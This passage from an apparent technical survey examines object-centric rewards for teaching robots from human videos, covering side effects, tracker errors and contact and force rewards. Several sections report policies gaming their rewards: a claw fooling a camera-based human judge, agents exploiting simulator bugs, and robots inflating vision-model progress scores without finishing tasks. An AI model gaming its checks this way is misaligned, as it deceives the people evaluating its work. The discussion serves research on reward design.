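A learned reward is most likely to be wrong for a new body when that body has to pass through scenes that the videos don't contain. In the earlier pen example, if every video shows a hand scooping up all five pens, the cup holds either no pens or all five. A two-fingered gripper has to produce scenes with one, two, three and four pens in the cup, and no training frame shows how much progress these represent. The network might place them evenly between the start and the goal, but the training doesn't ensure this.

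X-MAGICAL partly avoids this difficulty because its three training bodies cover several strategies. When the gripper is the body left out, the short stick's videos still show blocks arriving one by one. A harder test would train the reward on the long stick alone and then use it to train the gripper. Comparing the two results would show how much success on unseen bodies depends on videos that already contain the right strategy.

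A slow robot falls behind a reward that advances the object's target position with the clock. If attempts end when the object is more than 8 cm from that target, as in *EgoEngine*, the robot may never finish one. If a person moves a cup 2 cm per step and the robot can manage only 1 cm, every attempt ends at step nine, before the robot can practise putting the cup down. X-Sim avoids this problem by advancing to the next waypoint only after the object reaches the current one.

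A goal-distance reward doesn't depend explicitly on time, but a robot's speed can still change which behaviour the reward favours. Suppose a block is 10 cm from its goal, and the reward at each step is minus the distance in centimetres. A robot with a wide gripper has to carry the block around a post, which keeps the block about 15 cm from the goal until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the block alone gives a total reward of −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100.

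| Robot | Steps for the detour | Cost of the detour | Cost of leaving the block | Better choice under the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 61 | 100 | make the detour |
| Slow | 12 | 108 | 100 | leave the block |

Two robots with the same goal have different best policies because one moves more slowly, even though the reward doesn't refer to the robot's body. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving up is the slow robot's best policy only if the detour takes more than about 110 steps, so the difference matters mainly for long tasks or very slow bodies.

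Potential-based shaping would solve this problem. If the designer uses minus the distance as the potential Φ and adds a reward of 1 for each step the block is at the goal, the shaping contributes the same total whatever the robot does. The detour is then worth 0.9¹² × 10, or about 2.8, to the slow robot, and leaving the block is worth nothing. The distance still guides the robot step by step but no longer determines whether the trip is worthwhile. However, the system then needs a separate signal that the block has reached the goal, and that signal has to be right for scenes produced by bodies that no video shows.

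## What does the object description throw away, and when does that matter?

An object-centric reward r(φ(s)) gives the same score to all situations with the same object state φ(s), even if a person would rank them very differently. Suppose a robot has to move a cup across a table, and a wine glass stands in the way. One robot lifts the cup over the glass. Another drags the cup straight into the glass and knocks it to the floor. If φ records only the cup's position and the reward is 1 when the cup arrives, both robots get a reward of 1. No choice of r can distinguish the two outcomes, because φ leaves out the glass.

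The robot still has to settle on some behaviour, and its choice depends partly on which is easier. At 2 cm per step, dragging the cup takes 20 steps, while lifting it 10 cm, carrying it across and lowering it takes 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 1 is worth 0.82 if the robot drags the cup and 0.74 if it lifts it. A distance reward widens the gap. If the robot loses a point per step for every centimetre between the cup and its goal, it loses 380 points by dragging and about 670 by lifting.

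The robot's habits before training matter too. Engineers often fine-tune an existing policy and penalize it for straying from where it started. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β )

Here τ is one attempt, p₀(τ) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If two behaviours earn equal reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose the starting policy usually drags the cup when it succeeds, and β is 0.5.

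| Behaviour | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drags the cup through the glass | 1 | 30% | 62% |
| Lifts the cup over the glass | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Never gets the cup there | 0 | 60% | 17% |

The success rate rises from 40% to 83%, and the robot breaks twice as many glasses.

### Damage to objects that nobody tracks

Luo and colleagues saw something similar when a simulated robot had to open a middle drawer by at least 54 mm while the drawer above it was already partly open. One of their rewards came directly from the simulator and was given only for completing the task. Over eight runs, training with it raised the success rate by 14.5 percentage points. In 3.7 (± about 2.3) of those points, the robot also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. So about a quarter of the improvement came with a side effect that the reward didn't cover.

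A reward for following the object's whole path prevents some of this damage. If a person lifts a cup over a glass, the cup's path includes the lift, so a robot that follows the path will lift the cup too. But this protects only a glass that stands where the person's glass stood, and only from the cup. The robot's elbow could still knock the glass off the table while the cup follows the path perfectly.

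### Heat, locks and what a box hides

Objects that φ includes can also change without their description changing. In *GORDON*'s graph, a kettle has the same box whether it is empty or full, hot or cold, and a closed door has the same box whether or not it is locked. A robot told to dry a plate and put it in the rack would earn the same reward for putting it there wet.

Adding visual features to the nodes, as VIRL does, could help with the wet plate. It wouldn't help with the kettle's temperature or the lock, since an ordinary camera doesn't record either. For those, the designer needs another sensor or has to reward an event that indicates the state, such as the key turning.

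Boxes also leave out shape, so an upside-down mug fits the same box as an upright one, and a shoe fits the same box with its heel and toe swapped. Tracking the full pose distinguishes these cases, but the six numbers of a pose don't show whether a pair of scissors is open or closed. Dan and colleagues, whose X-Sim tracks poses, suggest using vision models to estimate how the parts of a door or drawer move, and representing soft objects as collections of particles, though they consider these techniques still immature.

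Two-dimensional tracks lose depth, which can change what the robot learns. HuDOR's reward compares the average displacement of an object's points in the image. Suppose the camera looks straight down from 50 cm with a focal length of 600 pixels, and a piece of bread lies 4 cm to one side of the point directly below it. The bread's centre then appears 600 · 4 / 50 = 48 pixels from the middle of the image. If a person lifts the bread 10 cm, its centre appears at 600 · 4 / 40 = 60 pixels. Sliding it 1 cm outward along the table also puts it at 600 · 5 / 50 = 60 pixels. A robot could therefore earn the full reward for a 10 cm lift by sliding the bread 1 cm. The individual tracks distinguish the two motions, because the bread's image becomes a quarter wider when it rises, but averaging them removes this difference. Filming from the side or adding a depth camera solves the problem.

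### Tasks that end where they began

A robot checks whether a drawer is empty by pulling it out 30 cm and shutting it again. In a seven-step demonstration, the drawer is at 0, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 0 cm. The table compares a robot that copies the demonstration with one that never touches the drawer, using plain distances in centimetres.

| Reward | Drawer untouched | Drawer opened and shut |
|---|---|---|
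| Distance to the demonstrated end state, summed | 0 | −90 |
| Change from start to finish, scored at the end | no change, as in the demonstration | no change, as in the demonstration |
| Distance to the demonstrated path, summed | −90 | 0 |

As with the shaken bottle, the goal-distance reward favours doing nothing, and the before-and-after reward is the same for both robots. The version by Cui and colleagues, which compares the directions of two changes, is undefined here because a change of zero has no direction.

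Following the whole path recovers the task because the reference contains the order of events. The reference also sets how many times each event happens, so a robot that follows a video of five wipes will stop after five, even if the counter it is wiping needs ten.

A small memory can be enough, such as the robot's current waypoint number in X-Sim. When the drawer is 10 cm out, the object state is the same whether the drawer is opening or closing, but the waypoint number is different, so the reward can favor opening it in one case and shutting it in the other. For the drawer check, a single flag that switches on once the drawer has been 25 cm open would be enough. The robot then gets its reward for a shut drawer only if the flag is on. Repeated actions need a counter. The activity marks in *GORDON* are also a kind of memory, but they record only that an object has moved, not how far, how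 often or in what order.

Memory doesn't help with events that happen between observations. Robometer, a reward model that Luo and colleagues tested, scores eight frames from a 300-step attempt, or about one every 43 steps. A drawer that opens and shuts within 40 steps may not appear open in any of them. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using only scores from a video-reasoning model, lists missed brief events among three errors that recurred in all the models it examined.

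### What ignoring appearance buys

Throwing information away also protects a reward from changes that don't matter. Protopapa and colleagues took recorded successes and failures on the two-shoe task, re-rendered them with different scene and object colours, and scored them with the same trained rewards. The table gives the ratio ρ from their earlier comparison, where ρ is below 1 when successes score better than failures.

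| Reward | Original colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, from images | 0.898 | 1.759 |
| GraphIRL, from boxes | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| *GORDON*, from boxes | 0.629 | 0.629 |

After the colour change, successful attempts received 76% more penalty under XIRL than failed ones, so a robot could have scored better by failing. The box-based rewards stayed exactly the same because the simulator supplied the boxes regardless of colour. A real robot needs a detector to find shoes in pixels, and an unusual colour or dim light could make it miss one. The test shows how badly a colour change can hurt an image-based reward, but not how much it would hurt a box-based reward that relies on a detector.

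Ignoring the other objects in the scene can also help. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer gave attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 it gave successes and well above the 0.32 average over all attempts. Training on this reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, which the success rate alone would not show.

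To fix this, the researchers took the frames from each attempt, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting pose in the simulator, rendered the frames again, and had Robometer score those. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored 0.19 on average, and training increased such attempts no more than the simulator's own completion reward did. In a stacking task with a decoy cube, three runs on the repaired reward raised success from 19% to 82% with no stacks of the wrong cube. Without the repair, the wrong cube's share of attempts had risen from 20% to 69%.

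Like any reward defined on named objects, the repaired reward misses changes to everything else. If a robot stacks the right cube but knocks everything else off the table, Robometer receives an image in which the other objects are back in their places.

### When the description itself is wrong

In the cases so far, φ omits some information but is accurate about the rest. On a real robot it also makes errors, often during a grasp, when they matter most, because that is when the gripper hides the object most.

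When the detector misses an object in the reward of Kumar and colleagues, the list for each remaining box also loses a number, the distance to the missing object, and the network can't process the shorter lists. The program has to fill in something, such as the object's last known position. That is a good guess if a cup is hidden behind the gripper, but a bad one if the gripper has just knocked the cup off the table.

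If the tracker swaps the labels of two identical objects, the reward can stay wrong. For example, if two identical shoes lie 30 cm apart, each seems to have moved 30 cm after the swap. That is far more than the 1.5 mm that makes a shoe active in *GORDON*, so both could count double for the rest of the attempt although nobody has touched them. *GORDON* smooths the activity signal, which may absorb a swap of a frame or two but probably not a permanent one.

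Small random errors in the boxes are less serious. In the noisy-box test described earlier, *GORDON* without the robot in its graph still separated successes from failures. This is limited evidence about real trackers, because the test included no missed detections, swaps or hidden objects. Its errors were independent from frame to frame, so they tended to cancel over an attempt, whereas the tracked position of a hidden shoe can stay wrong for seconds. The errors were also typically 1 cm, much larger than the 1.5 mm threshold in the activity rule. If the noise reached that rule, almost every object would have seemed to move in almost every frame, even after smoothing, and the weighting by activity may have played no part in the result.

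### Can a policy fool the tracker or the simulator?

Robots have learned to fool judges who rely on a camera. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, mostly from the researchers involved. In one, a simulated claw was trained to grasp an object by having a person compare video clips and choose the better one. The person had a single view, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues for depth. The judge was a person rather than a tracking program, but the same information was missing as in the bread example.

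Automatic judges of video have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward, training fails mainly because the robot learns to raise the predicted progress without doing the task. One recurring cause is that the models give credit when objects are close together or lined up but the task isn't finished. A reward based only on distance to the goal inherently has this weakness, which is why *GORDON* needed its terminal bonus.

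HuDOR, Motion Prediction Reward and Visual Entity Graphs all computed rewards from tracked or detected objects while a real robot was learning, and none reports a policy that learned to exploit the tracker's errors. This is weak evidence that policies won't do so, because none of the robots practised for more than about an hour and a half per run. Human2Sim2Robot's policies practise for far longer, but in a simulator that supplies exact positions, so there are no tracking errors to exploit.

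Policies trained in a simulator can exploit its errors. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hiders discovered that pushing a ramp into a corner at a particular angle forced it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because the simulator let them apply force to themselves without touching the ground. An object-centric reward depends on an object's position and not on how it got there, so it would have rewarded pushing the ramp through the wall. None of the papers on the robot systems covered here reports such a case. The usual protection is that a behaviour that depends on a simulator error should fail on the real robot, where someone will notice it.

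### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for the broken glass is to add the glass to the description. But if every object is connected to every other, going from 3 objects to 10 raises the number of ordered pairs to process from 6 to 90, and the cup's share of a plain average over nodes falls from a third to a tenth. Extra nodes can also create unintended goals. If the glass stood in different places in different training videos, the average goal embedding has the same problem as it did with the two shoes, and the robot could earn reward by moving a glass that it should leave alone.

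Visual features on each node may, as noted for VIRL, bring back some of the sensitivity to appearance.

A penalty for disturbing other objects addresses the problem directly. In *Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum* (2022), a robot arm has to push a cube off a table without touching the obstacles around it. One of its three objectives gives −1 whenever an obstacle is moving and +1 otherwise. This makes sense if the robot can do the task without disturbing other objects, but often it can't. Luo and colleagues tried keeping Robometer's score only when no unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successes in 512 attempts, 85 broke that rule, because opening one drawer jiggles the others. Training under the rule cut successes to 25. Wrong-drawer failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but mostly because the robot now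 accomplished very little at all.

A better penalty would distinguish nudging an object from breaking it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases its penalty on comparing the states the robot can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline. The paper's preferred baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing on its latest step. Using the starting state instead would give the robot a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as someone eating their dinner. The penalty is small for a drawer that has moved 2 mm, because the robot can move it back, and larger for a smashed glass, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the glass is intact.

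The paper presents this as a partial solution, because other bad incentives may remain. Working out which states remain reachable would also be hard for a robot in a kitchen. The calculation needs a description that includes the glass, so it doesn't help when φ contains only the cup.

Luo and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels the attempts that go wrong in a particular way, and compares their average reward with that of the attempts they could replace. If the bad attempts score higher, training should make them more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. In the cup example, the attempts that break the glass score 1 and the average is 0.4, so the check would raise a warning. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It can only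 detect damage that the starting policy already does and that somebody thought to label.

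## Which tasks depend on how the effect was produced?

One robot carries a cup of coffee by the handle, and another carries it with two fingers in the coffee. If the cup's position and orientation match at every moment, a reward computed from them gives both robots the same score, however well the cameras track the cup. The robots differ in *manner*, meaning the grip, force, speed, path and order of the actions that produce an effect. Researchers disagree about how often manner matters.

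### Two views of what a video should teach

Yin and colleagues think tasks seldom depend on how the effect was produced. In their view, the missing information is how the object should move, because robots already have general grasping programs and can move a gripper to any position and orientation.

For a gripper that holds an object firmly, a short equation supports them. Let Oₜ be the object's pose at time t and Gₜ the gripper's pose, both written as transformations in space. A firm grip keeps the gripper's pose relative to the object constant, so

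Gₜ = Oₜ · O₀⁻¹ · G₀

The object's path then fixes the gripper's path, and the robot only has to choose the grasp. According to a footnote in the paper, this choice can matter (a robot should take a tool by its handle and perhaps shouldn't hold a cup by its sides), and methods will eventually have to learn contact as well as object motion from videos.

*DONIC* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that tracking an object doesn't specify how the hands should support its motion. Its single policy controls two simulated five-fingered hands to follow recordings of people using both hands. One hand may steady a jar while the other turns it, and the two may touch it and let go at different times. The grip then changes during the task, so the equation above no longer holds, and many different hand motions fit the same object path.

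How common such tasks are depends on what people record. Sun and colleagues looked at the moments when at least one hand touched the object. Both hands touched it in 16% to 39% of those moments in five public datasets, and in 66% in their own dataset, which they designed around two-handed work.

The two groups therefore disagree less than their statements suggest. Yin and colleagues assume that a ready-made program supplies the grasp, which then stays the same. Their view is most doubtful when that grasp doesn't suit the task or the fingers have to keep changing their hold.

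### Sorting tasks by what manner changes

Some tasks do not depend on how the robot produces the effect. If the task is to push a block to a mark, a reward on the block's position is enough, because it does not matter whether the robot pushes with a closed gripper or a knuckle.

In other tasks, how the robot does one stage affects a later one. A robot can successfully lift a mug with its palm over the rim, but then it can't pour. A reward that covers both stages could teach the robot to avoid this grip, as long as it also measures whether the water arrives. The learning signal may be weak, though. If pouring comes 100 time steps after the grasp, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the pouring reward to 37% of its full value when the robot chooses its grip. With 0.95, the factor that Hong and Zhang use, the figure is 0.6%. And if a designer gives each stage its own reward and policy, as *GORDON*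 does, the lifting policy never receives the pouring reward.

The way a robot performs a task can also have an effect that the tracker misses. A screw with a 1 mm thread pitch sinks 1 mm per turn, so if the last 15 degrees do the tightening, the head moves only 0.04 mm in that time, far too little for any tracker described so far to detect. When a robot wipes a table, the cloth can follow the same path whether it presses hard enough to remove a stain or barely touches the surface. Tests can miss such effects too. *HandMimicX* includes a nail-hammering task, but its simulated test counts an attempt as successful when the hammer passes through five target poses and doesn't measure whether a nail goes in.

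Finally, the movement itself can be the task. *HDMI* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot on motions taken from ordinary videos of people. In one routine, the robot climbs a small staircase, bows, sits on the stairs, waves, jumps off and walks back. No object moves, so an object-only reward would be the same whatever the robot did. *HDMI*'s reward measures how closely the robot's body follows the person's, so it only makes sense for a robot with a waist to bend and an arm to wave. The real robot completed the sequence three times in a row, with people occasionally steadying its back for safety.

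A gentle handover mixes these cases. Part of its gentleness shows in the object's motion, including its speed. DONIC's object reward contains the factor exp(−14 · ‖v − v*‖), where v is the object's velocity in metres per second and v* is the recorded velocity. If the robot moves a cup 0.1 metres per second too fast, this factor drops to about 0.25. But the cup's motion doesn't show how hard the robot is still gripping it when a person tries to take it.

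### Rewarding contact at a place on the object

A reward can specify where a robot should touch an object and leave the rest of the hand's motion open. Hsieh, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DexMan*, do this for a simulated humanoid with two five-fingered hands. For each fingertip or palm point of the person in the video, their program finds the nearest point on the object's surface. It keeps the pair if the two are close enough to suggest contact. During training, the robot earns a reward for bringing the matching point of its own hand to that place. Without its weights, the reward for one pair is

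r = exp( −λ · ‖p − v‖² )

Here p is the point on the robot's hand, v is the point on the object, and λ sets how fast the reward falls with distance. Another factor raises the reward when the inner side of the finger faces the surface, which discourages the robot from touching things with the back of its hand.

The point v is fixed to the object, so it moves with it. Suppose a person takes a mug by its handle, 5 cm from the mug's centre, and the robot's mug is rotated a quarter turn from the person's. Its handle is then about 7 cm from where the person's was. A target fixed in the room would send the finger to a spot beside the mug's bare wall, while a target fixed to the mug would stay on the handle. Hsieh and colleagues criticize DexMachina, an earlier system, for using targets fixed in the room. They also criticize rewards for touching whichever surface is nearest, because a robot can collect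 them through contacts that don't help it lift anything.

*DexDuet* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides each hand into the palm, the thumb and each finger. One reward compares each region's distance from the object on the person's hand with the same distance on the robot's. Where the person's region is close to the object, the reward also compares the nearest points on the surface. A second reward compares hand shape, using the directions of the palm and fingers relative to the object and the gaps between fingertips, scaled to the robot's hand.

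Contact rewards differ in how much of the person's grip they fix:

| Method | What has to touch | Where on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Zhang | the thumb and any other finger | anywhere |
| *HandMimicX* | the hand regions in use when the person first touched the object | anywhere |
| DONIC, Sun and colleagues | each fingertip in use at that moment of the recording | anywhere |
| DexMan, Hsieh and colleagues | each fingertip or palm point close to the object in the video | the person's nearest surface point |
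| DexDuet, Zhang and colleagues | the palm and each finger | the person's nearest surface point |
| HDMI, Weng and colleagues | a hand or foot | a marked point |

Rewards that specify where to touch the object fall between those that track only the object and those that copy the hand. They leave the arm's path and the joint angles open, and HDMI's version would suit any body with a part that can touch the object. But they pass on a human's choice of where to touch, which may not suit the robot. For example, the hand edge in Visual Entity Graphs may be wrong for a suction pad that has to lift a box from the top.

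### Tasks where contact terms changed success

Several groups have removed contact terms from a reward and retrained the robot. Performance fell most in DexMan, which reconstructs everything from ordinary video without depth data or object scans. Hsieh and colleagues used 50 real videos of two-handed tool use and 50 generated videos. An attempt counted as a success only if the object stayed within 3 cm and about 29 degrees of its path at every step.

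| Reward | Real videos | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.4% | 39.0% |
| Without the object-following term | 18.4% | 34.6% |
| Without the contact term | 7.2% | 7.8% |

The success test concerns only the object, yet removing the contact term did more harm than removing the term that rewards the object's motion. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reconstructed hand motion. A robot that copies the motion strictly attempts things that can't work, and one that copies it loosely may learn to avoid touching the object, because contact brings penalties. The contact term rewards the robot for taking hold. All the versions ran in simulation, and even with the complete reward the robot failed on most videos.

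Hong and Zhang removed the contact term from the reward when training robots to grasp five household objects, with five training runs each. Training became unstable and the success rate fell. Removing the object-following term mainly slowed learning. The contact term requires only that the thumb and any other finger touch the object, so even a crude description of a grip helped.

*HandMimicX* tests a broader set of hints. Its *interaction prior* records the shape of the hand, its position relative to the object, and the regions that touch, all from the moment of first contact in the video. The table gives simulated success rates with and without this prior.

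| Task | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Hang an umbrella on a hook | 64.1% | 83.9% |
| Stand a spray bottle upright | 64.5% | 81.9% |
| Put a cup on a rack | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Hammer a nail | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Lift a pepper | 75.9% | 87.8% |
| Sweep debris | 79.4% | 85.7% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Stack a bowl | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The prior made no real difference to placing the eggplant or stacking the bowl, where many grips work. It helped most with the umbrella and the spray bottle, which the robot has to hold so that it can turn them. Lifting a pepper is an exception, a simple task that still gained 12 points. No run removes only the contact reward, so the gains may come from the hand's shape or position rather than from contact.

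In DONIC's test, Sun and colleagues removed only the contact gate and kept the contact reward. The gate checks that a fingertip is within 3 cm of the object, because the simulator reports the force on a fingertip but not what the fingertip is touching. Without the gate, a finger pressing on the table counts as holding the object. They report that when they removed it, success fell from 86.8% to 81.1% on new motions with familiar objects, and from 57.3% to 48.8% on new objects.

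The percentages correspond to 46 versus 43 successes out of 53, and 94 versus 80 out of 164, with one policy trained per version. Success also depends partly on the hands, because the object's and the wrist's position errors must average at most 10 cm. An object 16 cm off its path can therefore pass if the wrist is within 4 cm of its own. On the familiar objects, the object's average position error was 10.3 cm with or without the gate.

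### Tasks where success held and the grip got worse

Weng and colleagues tested HDMI on eight simulated tasks without its contact reward and without the rule that ends a training attempt when the robot loses contact. The success rate hardly changed except on two tasks, moving a suitcase and pushing a box.

In the suitcase task, the converted human motion didn't quite produce a grip. A robot trained without the contact reward copied the flawed motion and failed to take hold, while one trained with the complete reward departed from the motion and grasped the suitcase. Weng and colleagues then used a recording of the successful robot as the reference, and the robot learned the task without the contact reward. This supports their conclusion that the contact reward was correcting errors in the reference, and it agrees with the DexMan results, where the reference was poor and the contact term mattered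 most.

In the box-pushing task, the robot is supposed to hook the L-shaped piece at the end of each arm over the box's edge. Without the contact reward, it often pressed against the flat side instead, which was less stable. The box still arrived about as often, but the success rate dropped sharply when the test also ended attempts that lost contact. So how the robot pushes can matter when its contact is precarious, even though pushing is the standard example of a task where only the result matters.

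HDMI's unchanged success rates only weakly support rewarding object motion alone. The robot still earned reward for following the person's body, with weights totaling 5, compared with 2 for the object's pose and 5 for contact. A robot that copies the whole body accurately brings its hands to about the right place anyway.

DexDuet gives the clearest measurements of grip. Zhang and colleagues say that a hand *holds* part of an object when it touches the part and its contact points don't slide along it. If a fingertip starts on a bottle's label and ends 2 cm further down, it has drifted 2 cm. Their contact score is computed over the moments when the person's hand holds a part, and it is higher the less the robot's corresponding hand drifts. The robot gets no credit if that hand isn't touching the part, even if its other hand is. They trained simulated five-fingered hands on seven demonstrations,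 three times each, with different rewards.

| Rewards added to object tracking and hand imitation | Object tracking | Contact score |
|---|---|---|
| Surface contact and hand shape | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Surface contact only | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Hand shape only | 86.4 | 65.4 |
| Neither | 76.7 | 49.0 |

Removing one of the two rewards barely affected how well the object followed its path, but it lowered the contact score by 9 to 15 points. Removing both also made the tracking worse, and 6 of the 21 runs failed. The two rewards overlap, so either one is nearly enough to keep the object on its path.

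Object tracking is therefore a poor measure of grip quality. Zhang and colleagues also paired DexDuet runs with DexMachina runs that tracked the object about equally well, and DexDuet had the higher contact score in 117 of 122 pairs. DexMachina has a contact reward too, and the two systems train differently, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of having one. In a separate test, eleven people watched 24 pairs of recordings with similar tracking and clearly different contact scores. In 251 of 264 judgments, they chose the higher-scoring recording as closer to how the human handled the object.

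A better grip could also help keep the object in place after the demonstration ends. DexDuet's hands kept the object within 5 cm of its final pose for another three seconds in 32% of attempts, compared with 16% for DexMachina. Part of this gap comes from tracking error, because DexMachina finished more than 3 cm from the final pose in 62 of 140 runs, while DexDuet did so in 11.

All these tests except the *HandMimicX* comparison kept a reward for following the person's hand or body throughout the motion. They show what contact terms add to imitation, but not how often a policy trained on a purely object-centric reward would find an adequate grip.

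### What happens with fewer fingers

A reward for contact with the little finger needs a rule for hands that don't have one. DexDuet compares only the fingers that the retargeting program can match. DONIC's formula has no such rule and averages over every fingertip the person used. If an engineer applied it unchanged to a four-fingered hand, a missing fingertip would count as zero. When the person used all five fingertips, the hand could earn at most 80% of the contact reward, which amounts to giving that reward less weight.

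Ignoring a missing finger works if the remaining ones can still hold the object. If a person holds a plate with the thumb on top and four fingers underneath, a hand with three fingers can use the same grip. But if a person clamps a card between the ring and little fingers, a hand without a little finger has only one contact, which isn't enough to hold the card.

DexDuet's reward may then discourage the alternative, because it penalizes contacts that the person didn't make. In the plate and dish rack experiment by Lum and colleagues, for example, the robot ended up clamping the plate between its middle and index fingers. A DexDuet-style reward would have penalized this grip if the person's middle and index fingers weren't touching the plate at that point.

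Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of hand on the same demonstrations. The four-fingered Allegro hand had the best object tracking score (94.8) but the lowest contact score (68.0, compared with about 80 for the three five-fingered hands). This fits the idea that a hand with fewer fingers can move the object well but has to hold it differently. The Allegro hand also differs from the others in size and shape, so the missing finger may not be the cause.

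### Touch and force

An object's path determines the total force on it but not how hard the fingers squeeze. Suppose two fingers on opposite sides hold a 0.5 kg bottle, which weighs about 4.9 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction lets each finger support up to half the force it presses with, so each has to press with at least 4.9 N. The bottle's motion is the same whether each finger presses with 5 N or 50 N, though 50 N might crush it.

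The contact rewards above don't settle this either. DexMan, DexDuet and *HandMimicX* reward closeness to the object and not force, and *HandMimicX* lists the lack of contact forces among its limitations. DONIC counts a fingertip as touching when it feels more than 0.5 N, so a light hold and a crushing one score the same. HDMI multiplies its contact reward by

min( exp( (F − F₀) / σ ), 1 )

where F is the contact force, F₀ is a threshold and σ sets how quickly the factor rises. Weng and colleagues describe this as rewarding sufficient but not excessive force. As written, the factor reaches 1 at the threshold and stays there, so it removes the incentive to press harder without penalizing a robot that does.

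Simulators calculate contact forces, but videos don't contain them. DONIC uses the simulator's forces only in the reward, and its policy receives no force readings, so it couldn't loosen its grip in response to one. *OCRA*, which reconstructs objects from several cameras, also gives its policy tactile data about properties that cameras show poorly. This data helps a robot sense how it is touching something, but adding it to the policy's input doesn't change which outcomes receive a higher reward.

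For wiping and tightening, a designer can measure the missing effect on the object, as force on the table or torque on the screw, whatever body produces it. A force plate under the table could measure the force, and the reward could give a point for each step in which it stays between, for example, 5 and 10 N. This reward would still be object-centric, and a robot with a suction pad could earn it by holding the cloth in its own way. Measuring an object doesn't help with a bow or a wave, because the task is the movement itself.

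### When copying the means pays

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people and animals, between *imitation*, which copies the demonstrator's actions, and *emulation*, which aims only for the same result. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Children (Homo sapiens)* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a tool. Some of the demonstrator's actions were necessary, but others, such as poking the tool into the top of the box, did nothing.

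When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both kinds of action. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking had no effect, they mostly skipped it and went straight for the reward. The children copied the useless actions with both boxes.

The chimpanzees' behaviour suggests that a robot should copy a person's actions when it can't find out what those actions do. A robot can discover through practice that a block reaches its mark from any side, because a reward defined on object state captures that effect. But it can't discover that a screw needs a firm last turn if the reward and the simulator leave out tightness. In that case, copying the person's last turn is safer, as copying was for the chimpanzees with the opaque box.

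Copying can also shorten the search when the effect is visible. In DexMan, the reward for the object's motion already specified the goal, but the robots rarely reached it without guidance on where to put their fingers. In the plate task by Lum and colleagues, following the fingertips gave no such gain, probably because the robot already started from the person's pose just before contact.

The children's strategy has greater drawbacks when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. Hsieh and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned from a video to lift a guitar. The person's arms were long enough to support the guitar easily. The smaller robot reproduced the general motion, but its arms ended up in awkward positions and it lost its grip.

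Copying also helps less when the robot's scene includes a constraint that the demonstration lacked. In one of Hong and Zhang's tests, the robot had to grasp an object without its hand or arm touching an obstacle. The human recordings contained no obstacle, so they added a large penalty for touching it and switched off the reward for following the copied motion wherever that motion would have hit it. On the real robot, following the predicted hand and object motion succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 53% for a simple reward for reaching the object. The gap was much wider in the obstacle-free trials described earlier (77% against 30%). The reaching reward did better with obstacles than without them, so the two sets of trials probably differed in other ways too.
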